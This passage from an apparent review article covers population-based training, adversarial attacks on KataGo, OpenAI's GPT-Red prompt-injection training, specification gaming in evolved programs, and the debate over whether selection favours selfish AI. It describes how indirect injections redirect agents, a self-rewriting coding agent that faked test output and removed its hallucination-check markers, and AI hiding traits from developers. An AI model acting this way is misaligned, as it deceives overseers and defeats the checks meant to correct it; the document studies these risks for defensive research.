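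On Nemotron, a mixture of mathematics, science, programming and instruction-following tasks, the average score rose from 49.3% to 60.6% and the best learner's score from 56.8% to 62.0%. A second run with a different random seed averaged 59.8%. On AppWorld, where agents complete everyday tasks by writing code, the average also rose on both test sets. On the harder set, however, the best independent learner scored 68.4% and the best in the population scored 64.2%, so training a population gives a more dependable result but not always a better model to deploy.

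Xu and colleagues also checked whether the population's advantage came only from finding better fixed settings. They combined its final hyperparameters on Nemotron into one configuration and trained eight new independent learners with it. These did better than the original independent learners but worse than the population. This suggests that copying weights or changing the settings over time also mattered, though settings suited to the end of training may work poorly at the beginning. Replaying the whole schedule in a single learner would have been a better test. When learners changed hyperparameters but could not copy one another, the Nemotron average was only 52.2%. On Enigmata, the learning rate rose early in training and then fell, as it might have in a schedule designed by hand.

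None of this helps if the checker is wrong. Before training, Xu and colleagues found that about half of Enigmata's boards for one sliding puzzle were unsolvable, so a model could get about half the points for that puzzle by always answering "no solution". Population-based training would have copied the first model that learned to do this.

### Teachers and students on one shared model

The problems in these experiments came from existing collections or generators. In *Absolute Zero*, an earlier method, one language model both writes and solves programming problems, and a Python interpreter checks them. *PopuLoRA* (Castanyer, Bradway and colleagues, 2026) divides the two jobs between four teachers, which write problems, and four students, which solve them. All eight are adapters on the same frozen model with 7 billion weights, so adding a member takes tens of megabytes instead of another full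 copy of the model.

The problems give part of a program's behaviour and ask for the missing input, output or code. A student's reward for each attempt is

- 1 for a correct answer,
- −0.5 for a wrong answer in the right format,
- −1 for an answer in the wrong format.

If the student solves a share s of its attempts at a problem, the teacher's reward is

- −1 if the problem is invalid, for example because its code doesn't run,
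- 0 if s = 0,
- 1 − s otherwise.

Teachers are therefore rewarded for writing problems that are hard but solvable. A problem solved in one of eight attempts gives the teacher a reward of 0.875, and a problem never solved gives none. If each attempt succeeds with probability q, the expected reward is 1 − q − (1 − q)⁸, which is highest when q is about 26%. The learnability score used for mazes is highest at 50%.

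Skill ratings determine which teachers and students are paired, with a preference for even matches, much like AlphaStar's prioritised sampling. Every ten training steps, new adapters replace the lowest-rated teacher and the lowest-rated student. Some are made by mutating one good adapter, for example by adding random noise to a third of its layers. Others are made by crossover, for example by taking each layer from one of two parents. The hyperparameters never change. In separate tests, new adapters took 10 to 20 steps to reach their parents' level, so a promising one may still be below that level when the next replacement is due.

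The single model that both wrote and solved problems soon solved nearly everything it wrote. Its programs became shorter and simpler, and by step 100 one problem was just a function that multiplied a number by three. Castanyer and colleagues argue that one network can satisfy both roles by writing valid problems that it finds easy to solve. In the population, solve rates repeatedly fell as teachers found harder problems and rose as students caught up. The population's programs also grew more complex and covered more kinds of structure throughout training, which would not have happened if old problems were only returning as students forgot them.

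The table shows results from the appendix on ten public programming and mathematics tests that were not used in training. Where a configuration had several teachers or students, the figures are averages for each role.

| Training | LiveCodeBench (programming) | MATH-500 | GSM8K (school mathematics) | All ten tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model in both roles | 16.5% | 65.5% | 85.6% | 42.3% |
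| One teacher / one student | 16.6% / 17.3% | 72.2% / 73.8% | 89.0% / 89.5% | 44.9% / 45.4% |
| Four teachers / four students | 27.1% / 27.4% | 69.8% / 70.0% | 84.2% / 84.6% | 44.9% / 45.5% |

Castanyer and colleagues report in their main text that the population's average beat the single model on every test. Their appendix gives different figures, with the single model ahead on GSM8K and on the 2024 AIME mathematics competition. The AIME difference is less than one problem out of 30, and the population leads overall in both sets of figures.

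Training with one teacher and one student produces most of the overall gain. The larger population did much better on LiveCodeBench, worse on the two mathematics tests in the table, and about the same overall. Castanyer and colleagues also attribute the gain mainly to separating the roles. Their results are good evidence for using a separate teacher, but much weaker evidence for using four.

PopuLoRA describes its comparison with the single model as "compute-matched" per adapter. Each adapter processes as many problems, makes as many attempts and receives as many updates as the single model. But the population has eight adapters, so in total it makes eight times as many attempts and receives eight times as many updates. Training it took only 1.31 times as long on the same machine (80 hours instead of 61) because the adapters share much of the work of running the frozen model. The extra training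 can help even an individual student, since it faces four teachers that have all been learning. Xu and colleagues avoided this imbalance by comparing eight learners with eight. An equivalent comparison for PopuLoRA would use eight independent single models, or one trained on eight times as many attempts.

### A reliable process or a robust agent

Xu and colleagues give strong evidence that their training process is robust to bad hyperparameters, since their population reached nearly the same accuracy from poor settings as from tuned ones. But their test problems were new examples of the same kinds of task, so the results don't show how the finished model would handle tools that return false information or a user who searches for inputs that make it fail. PopuLoRA's mathematics tests go further, because training used only programming problems, but they also include no opponent. In the continual-learning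 study described earlier, population-based training often did well when tasks changed, though part of its advantage came from fewer updates.

Copying can also leave a population with less protection than its size suggests. With poor settings on Enigmata, the population's highest- and lowest-ranked learners on the comparison problems differed by only one point on the test, compared with 19 points for independent learners. Developers want this consistency, but the members probably also share weaknesses because they descend from the same few ancestors.

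Population-based training could select for robust agents if the score used for selection measured robustness. This score can differ from the reward that each learner trains on, so a developer could use each learner's worst result over several disturbed conditions. Suppose one learner scores 80% normally and 40% when a tool fails, while another scores 75% and 70%. The developer would copy the first learner if selecting on the normal score, but the second if selecting on the worst score.

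## Go programs and language models trained against learned attackers

An agent that copes with every opponent in its training may still lose to an opponent trained specifically to beat it. KataGo, the strongest publicly available program for the board game Go, is an example. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained attackers that lost to amateurs but beat KataGo in more than 97% of games, at settings where KataGo is far stronger than any human.

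### How a weak player beats KataGo

KataGo learned by self-play. Its neural network suggests moves and estimates the chance of winning, and the program uses this network to search through possible continuations before each move. Researchers measure the search in visits, roughly the number of positions the program evaluates per move.

Wang and colleagues trained each attacker against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker learned only from its own moves, so that it would exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. During search, it predicted KataGo's replies using KataGo's network, which it could run on any position without access to the weights. An untrained attacker would lose every game against full-strength KataGo and learn little, so training began against early versions of the program. As the attacker's win rate rose, it faced later versions and then KataGo with more search.

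The first attacker tricked KataGo into passing too early when KataGo played without search. It won 99.9% of games after training with 0.13% as much computation as KataGo. Wang and colleagues then added a rule that forbade these passes, and the attacker lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. But when they trained a new attacker against the patched program, it found a different weakness. This attacker leads KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones and then captures the whole ring. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until the move before.

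The ring attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games when it used ten million visits per move, which would take over an hour per move on a fast home computer. Training the attacker took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo.

Amateurs beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats amateurs. This is a cycle like rock-paper-scissors, although the spinning-top account described earlier predicts few cycles involving highly skilled players.

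People can learn the attack too. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the attacker's games and then won more than 90% of games against a top-ranked KataGo bot without computer help. The weakness is therefore a general misjudgment of rings, and exploiting it doesn't require one exact sequence of moves.

### Three defences

KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting 0.08% of self-play games from positions in which a ring attack was under way. The original attacker soon stopped winning. Wang and colleagues then trained the attacker further against a defended version of KataGo from May 2023, and the attacker won 47% of games at 4,096 visits with a slightly different ring.

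Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2025), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested whether more thorough defences would hold. They used three standards for a robust program:

- It doesn't make losing blunders that a human would avoid.
- Training an attacker that can beat it takes a large amount of computation.
- It can efficiently overcome its weaknesses by searching more.

One defence came from KataGo's developers, who trained the program on ring positions for many more months. Another repeated the cycle of attack and defence for nine rounds. For the third, Tseng and colleagues trained a new program with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board directly. KataGo's convolutional network instead combines information from small neighbourhoods, which might explain why it misjudges large rings.

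For each defence, the researchers trained new attackers against the finished program. The table gives the results, including one figure from *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research institute FAR.AI.

| Defended program | New attacker | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Non-ring attack | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring attack | 4,096 | 65% |
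| KataGo, December 2023 | Same ring attack | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Another ring attack | 65,536 | 56% |
| After nine rounds | Ninth attacker in the sequence | 65,536 | 42% |
| After nine rounds | Attacker from outside the sequence | 512 | 81% |
| After nine rounds | Same outside attacker | 4,096 | 4% |
| Vision transformer | Ring attack | 65,536 | 78% |

KataGo is superhuman from about 64 visits, so even the rows with 512 visits describe very strong play. The attackers had different amounts of training, so the table can't be used to rank the defences, but it does rule out the convolutional network as the sole cause of the vulnerability. Tseng and colleagues suspect self-play, because an agent that plays only copies of itself has little reason to explore positions that both sides misjudge.

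### Nine rounds of attack and defence

The nine-round defence, iterated adversarial training, worked as follows:

1. Start with undefended KataGo and the original ring attacker.
2. Train the defender further, with 18% of its games against a frozen copy of the latest attacker and the rest in self-play. Stop when its win rate against the attacker levels off.
3. Train the attacker further against a frozen copy of the new defender. Stop when it wins most games or reaches a computing limit.
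4. Return to step 2, for nine rounds in total.

The self-play games preserved the defender's general strength. But Tseng and colleagues used a far higher share of games against an attacker than KataGo's official training did, because they were willing to give up some ordinary skill for robustness.

The defender did well against known attackers. In each round, it soon won more than 95% of games against the latest attacker at 256 visits. It also beat the attackers from all earlier rounds, since its training data still included games against them. The attackers could still beat earlier defenders. Neither side was forgetting or cycling through old strategies, the usual signs that co-evolution has failed.

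The final defender was nevertheless easy to exploit. The ninth attacker, trained against it, won 42% of games at 65,536 visits. That attacker's training, including the earlier rounds, took only 26% as much computation as the defender's.

Tseng and colleagues also trained an attacker that had not played any of the intermediate defenders. It started from an early version of the original attacker and used less than 5% of the defender's computation. It won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096, and further training didn't help. The nine rounds had therefore increased the computation needed to attack a defender that searches deeply. They gave no such protection at 256 visits, where the new attacker learned to beat the final defender with less training than the original attacker had needed against undefended KataGo.

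The fifth, sixth and eighth attackers did rather badly against the defenders they had trained to beat, but the ninth attacker beat all of those defenders, even at high search. The earlier attackers had therefore probably got stuck, as AlphaStar's exploiters may have done, and their poor results made the defenders look more robust than they were.

### Why nine attackers were not enough

All nine attackers captured rings, which differed in size, position, and the stones inside them. People find these differences subtle and all the variations about equally hard to defend against. The defender, however, seems to have learned each variation largely separately.

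Suppose there are 100 variations, and training against one attacker teaches the defender that variation and four similar ones. Nine rounds then cover at most 45, and a new attacker needs only one of the 55 or more that remain. Twenty attackers with no overlap would cover all 100, as would five if the defender learned 20 variations from each. Tseng and colleagues similarly propose two remedies: finding many more attacks and getting the defender to generalize better from each one.

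Training the attackers in sequence also limits their variety. Each one starts from its predecessor, so it tends to find the nearest gap in the new defence and may never explore a distant one. The attack in the table that doesn't use a ring came from an attacker that started from a point before its ancestor had specialized in rings. Starting earlier doesn't guarantee a different attack, though, because the outside attacker that beat the nine-round defender had the same early start and still learned to capture rings.

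Training more attackers would take a lot of computation. In the nine rounds, attack took 18 times as much computation as defence. Training 100 attackers for 1,000 GPU-days each, a little less than Wang and colleagues used to make their original attacker effective again, would take 100,000 GPU-days, more than six times as many as it took to train the KataGo network they first attacked.

Nine related attackers, met one after another, were therefore too few, but the defender never trained against a large and varied population, so the experiment doesn't show that one would fail. Both groups name population methods such as PSRO and AlphaStar's league as possible defences, and Tseng and colleagues add that defending against any fixed attack takes little compute compared with finding it. New exploiters easily beat the league-trained *Street Fighter II* agents, which gives some reason to doubt these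 methods, but those agents were far weaker at their game than KataGo is at Go.

### One attacker and many defenders

In July 2026, OpenAI described a system in which one language model learned to attack a varied group of other language models while they learned to defend themselves (Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues, 2026, *GPT-Red*). The robot experiments had the population on the attacking side, with many adversaries training against one robot.

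The attacks are mainly prompt injections. In an indirect injection, an outsider places instructions in an email, web page or file that a language-model agent reads. If the agent follows them, it could leak private data or run a harmful program. In a direct injection, the user tries to override rules set by the service's developer.

For indirect injections, training works roughly as follows:

1. Choose a task, a defender and a goal for the attacker, such as leaking simulated private data.
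2. Choose the one place that the attacker may change, such as the text of a single web page.
3. Let the attacker draft an attack, test it on the defender, revise it and submit a final version.
4. Check that the attack stays within the limits. An invalid attack earns zero.
5. Put the attack in place and let the defender continue its task.
6. Reward the attacker if it achieves its goal. Reward the defender if it ignores the attack and completes the original task.
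7. Update both models by reinforcement learning and return to step 1.

The defender's reward has to include performance on the original task, or the model could get a perfect score by refusing to read anything from outside. The game isn't strictly zero-sum, because neither side succeeds when an attack fails and the defender also fails its task. Limits on the attacker keep the contest useful, as they do for a robot's adversary. Here they rule out attacks that no real outsider could carry out.

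Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker succeeded much more often by revising one attack after each of the defender's responses than by spending the same number of queries on independent attempts. The difference was especially large when the attacker had many queries.

During training, the attacker's success rate repeatedly rose and fell as the attacker found new strategies and the defender learned to resist them. This pattern could come from real progress or from cycling through the same strategies. To tell which, Wallace and colleagues tested attackers from different points in training against defenders from different points. Later attackers almost always did better against every version of the defender, which is good evidence of progress.

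In a controlled comparison of smaller defenders, those that trained against a learning attacker improved fastest and ended up the most robust on held-out direct injections. Defenders that trained against a fixed attacker did worse, even when that attacker could test and revise its attacks.

### Collapse with a single defender

When Wallace and colleagues used only one defender in preliminary experiments, the attacker often settled on a narrow class of strategies. An example with invented success rates shows why several defenders can help:

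| Attacker's behaviour | Defender 1 | Defender 2 | Defender 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always strategy A | 80% | 10% | 10% | 33% |
| Always strategy B | 10% | 80% | 10% | 33% |
| Always strategy C | 10% | 10% | 80% | 33% |
| Test first, then choose | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |

An attacker that trains only against defender 1 does best by always using strategy A, because testing first uses up queries without helping. An attacker that trains against all three defenders does far better by testing first. For the same reason, varied partners teach a cook to watch before choosing a direction. Training against several defenders has this effect only if they have different weaknesses. If one strategy beat all of them, the attacker would still learn to use only that strategy. Wallace and colleagues therefore stress including defenders that resist different types of attack.

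To test whether the attacker adapted, Wallace and colleagues trained an early version against nine frozen defenders. They then tried the attacks it found for each defender on the other eight. The attacks often failed to transfer, which they interpret as evidence that the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each defender.

Unequal strength among the defenders could explain part of this result, because an attack that barely beats a weak defender would fail against a strong one even if the attacker never changed its strategy. The frozen defenders also couldn't learn in response, so the test is evidence that varied defenders help, but not that training both sides together does. The evidence for training both sides together comes from a different experiment, in which attackers that trained alone did well mainly against their own defender and were more likely to collapse.

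The full version of GPT-Red started from GPT-5.5, OpenAI's best model at the time. Its training took about as much computation as the reinforcement learning stage of a recent GPT-5 model. OpenAI's announcement, *GPT-Red* (2026), reports that the model found working attacks on GPT-5.1 in 84% of scenarios that it had not trained on, compared with 13% for human attackers. Some of this lead comes from GPT-Red's ability to query the defender many times. An ordinary GPT-5.5 with a single attempt roughly matched the human attackers, and it improved considerably when it could also test its attacks on the defender.

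### What GPT-5.6 learned

After training GPT-Red, OpenAI used it to generate attacks for training GPT-5.6. GPT-5.6 was not part of GPT-Red's training population, and OpenAI did not produce it by selection. OpenAI trained it with reinforcement learning on a wide range of tasks, with GPT-Red's attacks mixed in. GPT-Red's own defenders also learned without copying the best or discarding the worst, so the project used a population without selection.

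Wallace and colleagues tested GPT-5.6 against indirect injections, using attacks and tasks withheld from training. They ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half, and kept the stronger half for testing. They also withheld one set of tasks from each area, such as web search, and all agentic coding tasks. GPT-5.6's success rate as a defender in these tests rose during training to between just over 50% and 89%.

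In a separate exercise, GPT-Red attacked each recent model in scenarios modelled on a public competition, and could query the model and revise its attacks. Fewer than 4% of its attempts on GPT-5.6 succeeded, and the rate had fallen with every new model since GPT-5.3. The tests did not include the additional safeguards in OpenAI's products, so real attackers would probably succeed less often.

The human-written attacks came from the competition, which Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026) ran to measure how vulnerable agents are to indirect injection. When Wallace and colleagues replayed these attacks, GPT-5.6 resisted all of them. The automatic grader recorded one attack as successful, but a human check showed this was a grading error.

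GPT-5.6 also resisted 95.9% of one difficult class of direct injections, while GPT-5.1 resisted 5.2%. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, the largest of the three GPT-5.6 models, failed on 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct injections and kept its normal abilities. We can't tell how much of the improvement came from GPT-Red, because the models differ in many other ways and the comparison doesn't include a version of GPT-5.6 trained without GPT-Red's attacks. The experiment with smaller defenders is better evidence of GPT-Red's effect.

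The figure of under 4% is also easy to misread. OpenAI defines the success rate as

successful attacks ÷ queries to the defender

An attacker that fails 24 times in every scenario and then succeeds on its 25th query has a success rate of 4% per query, even though it eventually wins in every scenario. GPT-5.6's 4% is a share of queries, while GPT-5.1's 84% is a share of scenarios, so comparing them would greatly exaggerate the improvement. Counting every query also helps to explain how GPT-5.6 could fail on up to half of the attacks in some withheld sets, because those sets contain GPT-Red's strongest attacks, while the 4% includes every failed draft.

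### Fresh attackers and old ones

Tseng and colleagues trained new attackers against the final Go program. Wallace and colleagues report no such test for GPT-5.6, which had trained on attacks from GPT-Red. They trained GPT-Red against models up to GPT-5.5. When GPT-Red attacked GPT-5.6, it could revise its attacks but not update its weights.

The closest equivalent in the Go study is each defender's match against the attacker it had just trained against. The Go defenders also did well, losing only a few percent of games, but a newly trained attacker then won 42%. The test of GPT-5.6 is somewhat harder because GPT-Red can examine a new target and change its approach, while the Go attackers mostly repeated one plan. But what an attacker learned from older models can still limit it, even if it adapts within a single attempt.

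The human-written attacks are an easier test, because people wrote them for earlier models and couldn't adapt them to GPT-5.6's defences. The defended KataGo also stopped losing to the original ring attacker, but then lost to a retrained version of it. A comparable test for GPT-5.6 would freeze the model, keep training GPT-Red against it until the success rate levelled off, and report the share of scenarios in which GPT-Red succeeded and how much computation it needed. Few outsiders would have enough computation to do this, given how much GPT-Red took.

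A later test by a competitor gives a less favourable picture. In July 2026 Anthropic compared its new model, Claude Opus 5, with other companies' models on a benchmark of indirect injections. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) reproduces these success rates:

| Model | Within 15 attempts |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
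| GPT-5.5 | 20.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 43.9% |

GPT-5.6 Sol did only slightly better than GPT-5.5, although OpenAI's tests had found a clear improvement. GPT-5.6 may have learned to resist the kinds of attack that GPT-Red produces, with only weak carryover to other kinds. That would match the results in Go. However, the two companies may have run the models with different settings, and Anthropic helped to develop the benchmark, so its own models may have had an advantage. These caveats matter less for the comparison between two OpenAI models.

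The mismatch is clearer with the two smaller models. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that Terra scored 94.6% and Sol 91.0% on a set of known attacks through search results and other tools. But in Anthropic's test, attackers succeeded against Terra about one and a half times as often as against Sol. A developer who relied on either test alone could therefore choose the wrong model for an agent that handles untrusted text.

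A single attempt against GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded 3.1% of the time, close to the rate in OpenAI's exercise. If attempts were independent, at least one of 15 would succeed in about 38% of cases (1 − 0.969¹⁵). The measured rate was 20%, which suggests that successful attacks are concentrated in some situations that are far more vulnerable than others.

Anthropic's benchmark consists of 1,130 broadly applicable attacks in 28 scenarios, according to the technology site TechFeed. This fixed collection can reveal weaknesses that OpenAI's tests missed, but it can't search for a model's remaining ones, so it doesn't replace a newly trained attacker either.

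OpenAI has since replaced GPT-5.6 with GPT-6 Astra. In tests with its latest internal attackers, OpenAI reports, Astra was significantly more resistant to jailbreaks, which are attempts to get harmful help that a model would normally refuse to give. Testing with newer attackers is stricter than replaying old attacks, but it would match the Go study only if those attackers had trained against Astra itself.

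## Agents that exploit their score, and the prediction of selfish AI

The Go attackers beat KataGo by steering it into positions that it misjudged. An evolving population can exploit errors in its fitness measure in much the same way, although nobody trains it to look for them. Selection copies whatever scores well, so a member that scores well without doing the intended task spreads as fast as one that does it, and often appears sooner because the shortcut is easier.

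### Loopholes in the fitness function

*The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts of such shortcuts from researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures. One of them, Peter Krcah, wanted to evolve creatures built from blocks that jumped as high as possible. He first defined fitness as the greatest height a creature's centre of gravity reached, and some creatures scored well by being tall towers that never moved. He then measured how far the block that started lowest rose above the ground, and some creatures evolved a large head on a long, thin pole. They kicked off and fell head first, which swung the foot of the pole into the air, and they scored nearly ten times as high without jumping. Both measures would have worked for a body of fixed height, but evolution could change the body too.

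GenProg repairs faulty software by evolving changes to the code, and it scores each variant's fitness by the number of tests it passes. In one case, the tests for a sorting program checked whether the numbers in its output were in order. GenProg made the program always return an empty list, which passed because it contained no numbers out of order. In another experiment, fitness depended on how closely a program's output matched correct answers stored in files. One variant deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave every variant a perfect score.

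In one study, networks had to learn during their lifetimes which objects were food and which were poison. The answer changed every generation, so no network could inherit it. But the researchers always alternated food and poison, and the best networks ignored the objects and alternated between eating and refusing. Testing them on new objects in the same alternating order would not have exposed the trick. The researchers discovered it by analysing the networks more closely, then prevented it by presenting the objects in random order.

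Charles Ofria wanted to study how self-copying digital organisms, like those in the Avida experiments described earlier, tolerate mutations when they cannot evolve to copy faster. His software measured each mutant's copying speed in a separate test environment and removed the mutant if it was faster than its parent. Copying speeds rose anyway, because the test environment always supplied the same inputs and the organisms had evolved to stop copying when they received those inputs.

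Ofria then gave the test the same random inputs as the main environment. Organisms evolved that only sometimes performed the tasks that sped up their copying, so some passed by luck. Suppose a mutant performs such a task half of the time, which raises its average copying rate by 50%, and half of these mutants pass. Two generations of faster copying more than make up for the loss, because 0.5 × 1.5² = 1.125. Ofria finally succeeded by tracking copying speeds along each line of descent and removing any organism that would have outpaced its ancestors. Until then, any mutant that happened to be slow in the test and fast elsewhere survived, even though the organisms had no concept of a test.

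Lehman and colleagues chose their stories from 90 submissions because they were surprising, so the collection can't show how common such exploits are.

### Coding agents that rewrite themselves

A Gödel machine is a hypothetical program that rewrites its own code whenever it can prove that the change is an improvement. Such proofs are practically impossible for real AI systems, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Darwin Gödel Machine*, replaced them with tests. Their system evolves an archive of coding agents, starting from one simple agent:

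1. Pick a parent from the archive. Its chance rises with its test score and falls with the number of children it already has.
2. Let the parent read the logs of its own attempts, propose an improvement and edit a copy of its own code.
3. Test the new agent on ten programming tasks, and on more if it does well.
4. Add it to the archive if it still runs and can still edit code. Return to step 1.

Evolution changed the program around the agents' language model but not the model itself. For example, it added a tool that replaces one passage of a file instead of overwriting the whole file.

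After 80 rounds on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems, the best agent solved 50.0% of tasks, up from 20.0%. On Polyglot, which covers several programming languages, the score rose from 14.0% to 38.0% on the 50 tasks used for selection, but only from 14.2% to 30.7% on the full benchmark. With 50 tasks, luck typically shifts a score by six or seven points, and choosing the best of many agents favours lucky ones.

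Most of the gain was still real. The agent evolved on SWE-bench scored 28.9% on Polyglot, nearly as high as the agent evolved on Polyglot itself. Transfer in the other direction was weaker, raising the SWE-bench score from 20.0% to 24.5%. Progress was slower without the archive or when the original agent made all the edits. One two-week run cost about $22,000, according to The Decoder.

The language model sometimes wrote text that looked like the output of a successful test when it had run no test. Sakana AI's *The Darwin Gödel Machine* explains that this text entered the agent's working record, so the agent continued as if its changes had passed. This behavior came from the language model, not from selection.

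Selection did play a part when Zhang and colleagues tried to evolve agents that didn't invent tool results. They had the agent's code put a marker beside every genuine use of a tool. If markers appeared in the model's own text, the model was imitating tool use. One agent scored 1.67 out of a possible 2 through legitimate changes, such as better detection of invented tool results. Another scored 2 after only two edits in its line of descent because it had removed the markers, against its instructions. The model could then invent tool results without triggering the check.

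Agents with higher scores produce more offspring, so the selection rule favoured the agent that had disabled the check over the one that had partly solved the problem. Zhang and colleagues had hidden the checking code, and found that such exploits were more common when agents could see it. But the markers that the check relied on were in code that the agents could edit. The researchers caught the exploit because the archive records every change.

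Clark (2025) reports in *Import AI 401* a similar problem in another Sakana AI system, which wrote and recombined fast programs for graphics chips. Some of the programs turned out to be bogus because the system had found a way to cheat the evaluation.

### Good alone, worse together

A score can also leave out something important without any member exploiting it. *Evolution of collective behavior from individually optimized chemotactic agents* (Takata, Tang and colleagues, 2026) evolved simulated agents to follow a chemical to where it was strongest. The preprint, *Evolution of Collective AI Beyond Individual Optimization* (Takata, Maruyama and colleagues, 2024), gives the details. Each agent was alone in a field with five patches of the chemical, and its fitness was the amount it collected. Every ten generations, the researchers made 1,024 identical copies of the best agent, let each copy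 release the chemical as it moved, and recorded the average amount collected. This group score did not affect selection.

In a representative run, the group scored highest around generation 500, when the agents settled into stationary clusters. Lone agents kept their high scores after that, but the group's score fell back to roughly its level at generation 100 as the clusters grew slightly and began to drift. Selection didn't prevent this because, once a lone agent was near its best, mutations that left its own score unchanged could accumulate regardless of their effect on the group.

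The decline is better established than its cause. The 2026 abstract attributes it to a weaker link between what the agents sense and how they move. In the preprint, however, group scores tended to be higher when the link was weaker, with an average correlation of −0.41 between link strength and score over ten runs.

The 2026 paper concludes that individual incentives worked against the collective interest. But no agent gained from the group's decline, because all the group's members were clones and selection ignored the group test. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, defectors gain at other players' expense. The result is good evidence that an ability can decay when it isn't measured, but not that selection favours selfishness.

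### Hendrycks's argument

Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety makes the case for selfishness. Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin identified as sufficient for evolution by natural selection:

- **Variation.** Members of the population differ. Companies, armies and private users will want AI agents with different goals and limits.
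- **Inheritance.** New members resemble earlier ones. Developers reuse designs, data and trained networks, and agents can imitate one another.
- **Differences in reproduction.** Some variants spread more than others. Customers adopt the agents that serve them best, and competitors copy those agents.

Hendrycks argues that if AI development meets these conditions, natural selection will act on it, and only the strength of selection is uncertain. Selection will be strong if agents are varied, adapt quickly and face intense competition.

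Hendrycks then considers which traits will spread. He calls behaviour selfish if it spreads an agent's own information at the expense of others, whether or not the agent intends this. Suppose one company tells its agent never to break the law, while a rival tells its agent not to get caught. The rival's agent can do everything the law-abiding agent can, and more, so it will tend to be more successful. Agents that merely seem useful, or that a company can't easily switch off, will also last longer.

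Competition then weakens human control. A company checks its agent's work carefully at first, stops after months without errors, and lets the agent make broader decisions because rivals that do so are faster. Eventually AI systems develop their own successors, and people have little influence over what those successors are like.

Hendrycks doubts that reciprocity, which sustains cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, would protect people. Reciprocity works only while each side has something to offer the other, and people may have little to offer far more capable agents.

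### The comparison with breeding

In *The Selfish Machine*, Boudry and Friederich accept that AI development can meet Lewontin's conditions but deny that selfishness follows. Dog breeding meets the conditions too, and people have bred many dogs for obedience and low aggression. The conditions don't specify who or what does the selecting. Boudry and Friederich argue that Hendrycks starts with a broad sense of natural selection, which includes breeding, and then draws conclusions that hold only for selection without a breeder.

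Their criterion for domestication is human control of reproduction. By this standard, AI is domesticated, because developers decide which systems to build, release and withdraw. GPT-4 did not produce GPT-5 by competing in the wild and making altered copies of itself. Domesticated AI can still be dangerous, but the danger then comes from what its breeders want. People have bred fighting dogs, and an army could select for lethal AI.

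Boudry and Friederich do not think market competition changes this. Flying became much safer while airlines competed, because passengers cared about safety and accidents were costly. They accept that developers' poor understanding of their own networks matters for safety. But they deny that it makes selection blind in the way that favours selfishness, since farmers bred animals and crops for centuries without knowing about genes.

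Hendrycks anticipates the comparison in an appendix. He argues that developers under pressure select whatever keeps them competitive, so their choices are easy to interpret as natural selection. A careful developer can breed an unselfish agent, but others may build more selfish ones that outcompete it. People may also come to rely on an agent too much to withdraw it, and an agent that understands its training may hide the traits its developers want to remove.

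The two sides also mean different things by "selfish". *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates Hendrycks's argument, applies the word to an AI that helps people build more intelligent but less understandable AIs. For Boudry and Friederich, a self-aware AI is selfish if it wants to continue existing regardless of its designers' wishes. Competition could easily produce AI that erodes human oversight without producing AI that cares about its own survival.

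### Fitness, inheritance and speed

A small model with invented numbers shows what the disagreement depends on. Suppose a harmful trait makes an agent more useful to its owner, so it leaves 1.1 copies for every copy that a harmless agent leaves. In each generation, developers detect and remove a share q of the agents with the trait, and a share h of the remaining copies inherit it. While the trait is rare, the ratio of harmful to harmless agents changes each generation by a factor of about

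1.1 × (1 − q) × h

The table starts with the trait in 1% of agents and assumes perfect inheritance (h = 1).

| Detected per generation | Factor | Share after 50 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.10 | 54% |
| 5% | 1.045 | 8% |
| 10% | 0.99 | 0.6% |
| 20% | 0.88 | 0.002% |

Lewontin's conditions hold in every row, but the trait spreads only if developers catch fewer than about 9% of its carriers per generation. Boudry and Friederich are therefore right that the conditions alone don't predict selfishness. But their optimism requires that breeders can see the trait they want to remove. Unlike an airline crash, which can't be hidden, a program that returns an empty list can go unnoticed because it passes its tests.

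To control fitness, people running an evolutionary system have to write the selection rule and also prevent agents from tampering with the measurement. The Darwin Gödel Machine's agents couldn't change how the system chose parents, but one of them changed what the score measured.

Selection itself can make detection harder. Boudry and Friederich object that an AI would hide its selfishness only if it were already selfish, so the argument is circular. They add that a Darwinian version of the argument would need selfishness to build up over many generations without developers responding. Ofria's experiment weakens the charge of circularity, because his organisms had no motives to hide, yet his test removed the visibly fast copiers and left those whose speed it did not detect. The same could happen with any trait that is useful in practice and penalised in testing. The experiment is also consistent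 with their point about developers, since Ofria did respond and his third attempt worked.

AI systems inherit traits in a less orderly way than animals do. Boudry and Friederich argue that natural selection weakens when companies borrow one another's improvements or redesign systems from scratch. Redesign does help, since removing the trait from one copy in twenty would lower the factor at 5% detection from 1.045 to 0.993, and the trait would slowly disappear. Borrowing could have the opposite effect, because a profitable trait spreads faster if competitors copy it, just as genes for antibiotic resistance pass between unrelated bacteria.

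The faster agents are replaced, the less time people have to react. Fifty generations take half a century if companies replace their agents once a year, and about a day if they do so every half hour. The Darwin Gödel Machine made about six agents a day, few enough for a person to read every change. Hendrycks imagines AI systems changing their code thousands of times an hour, which nobody could follow.

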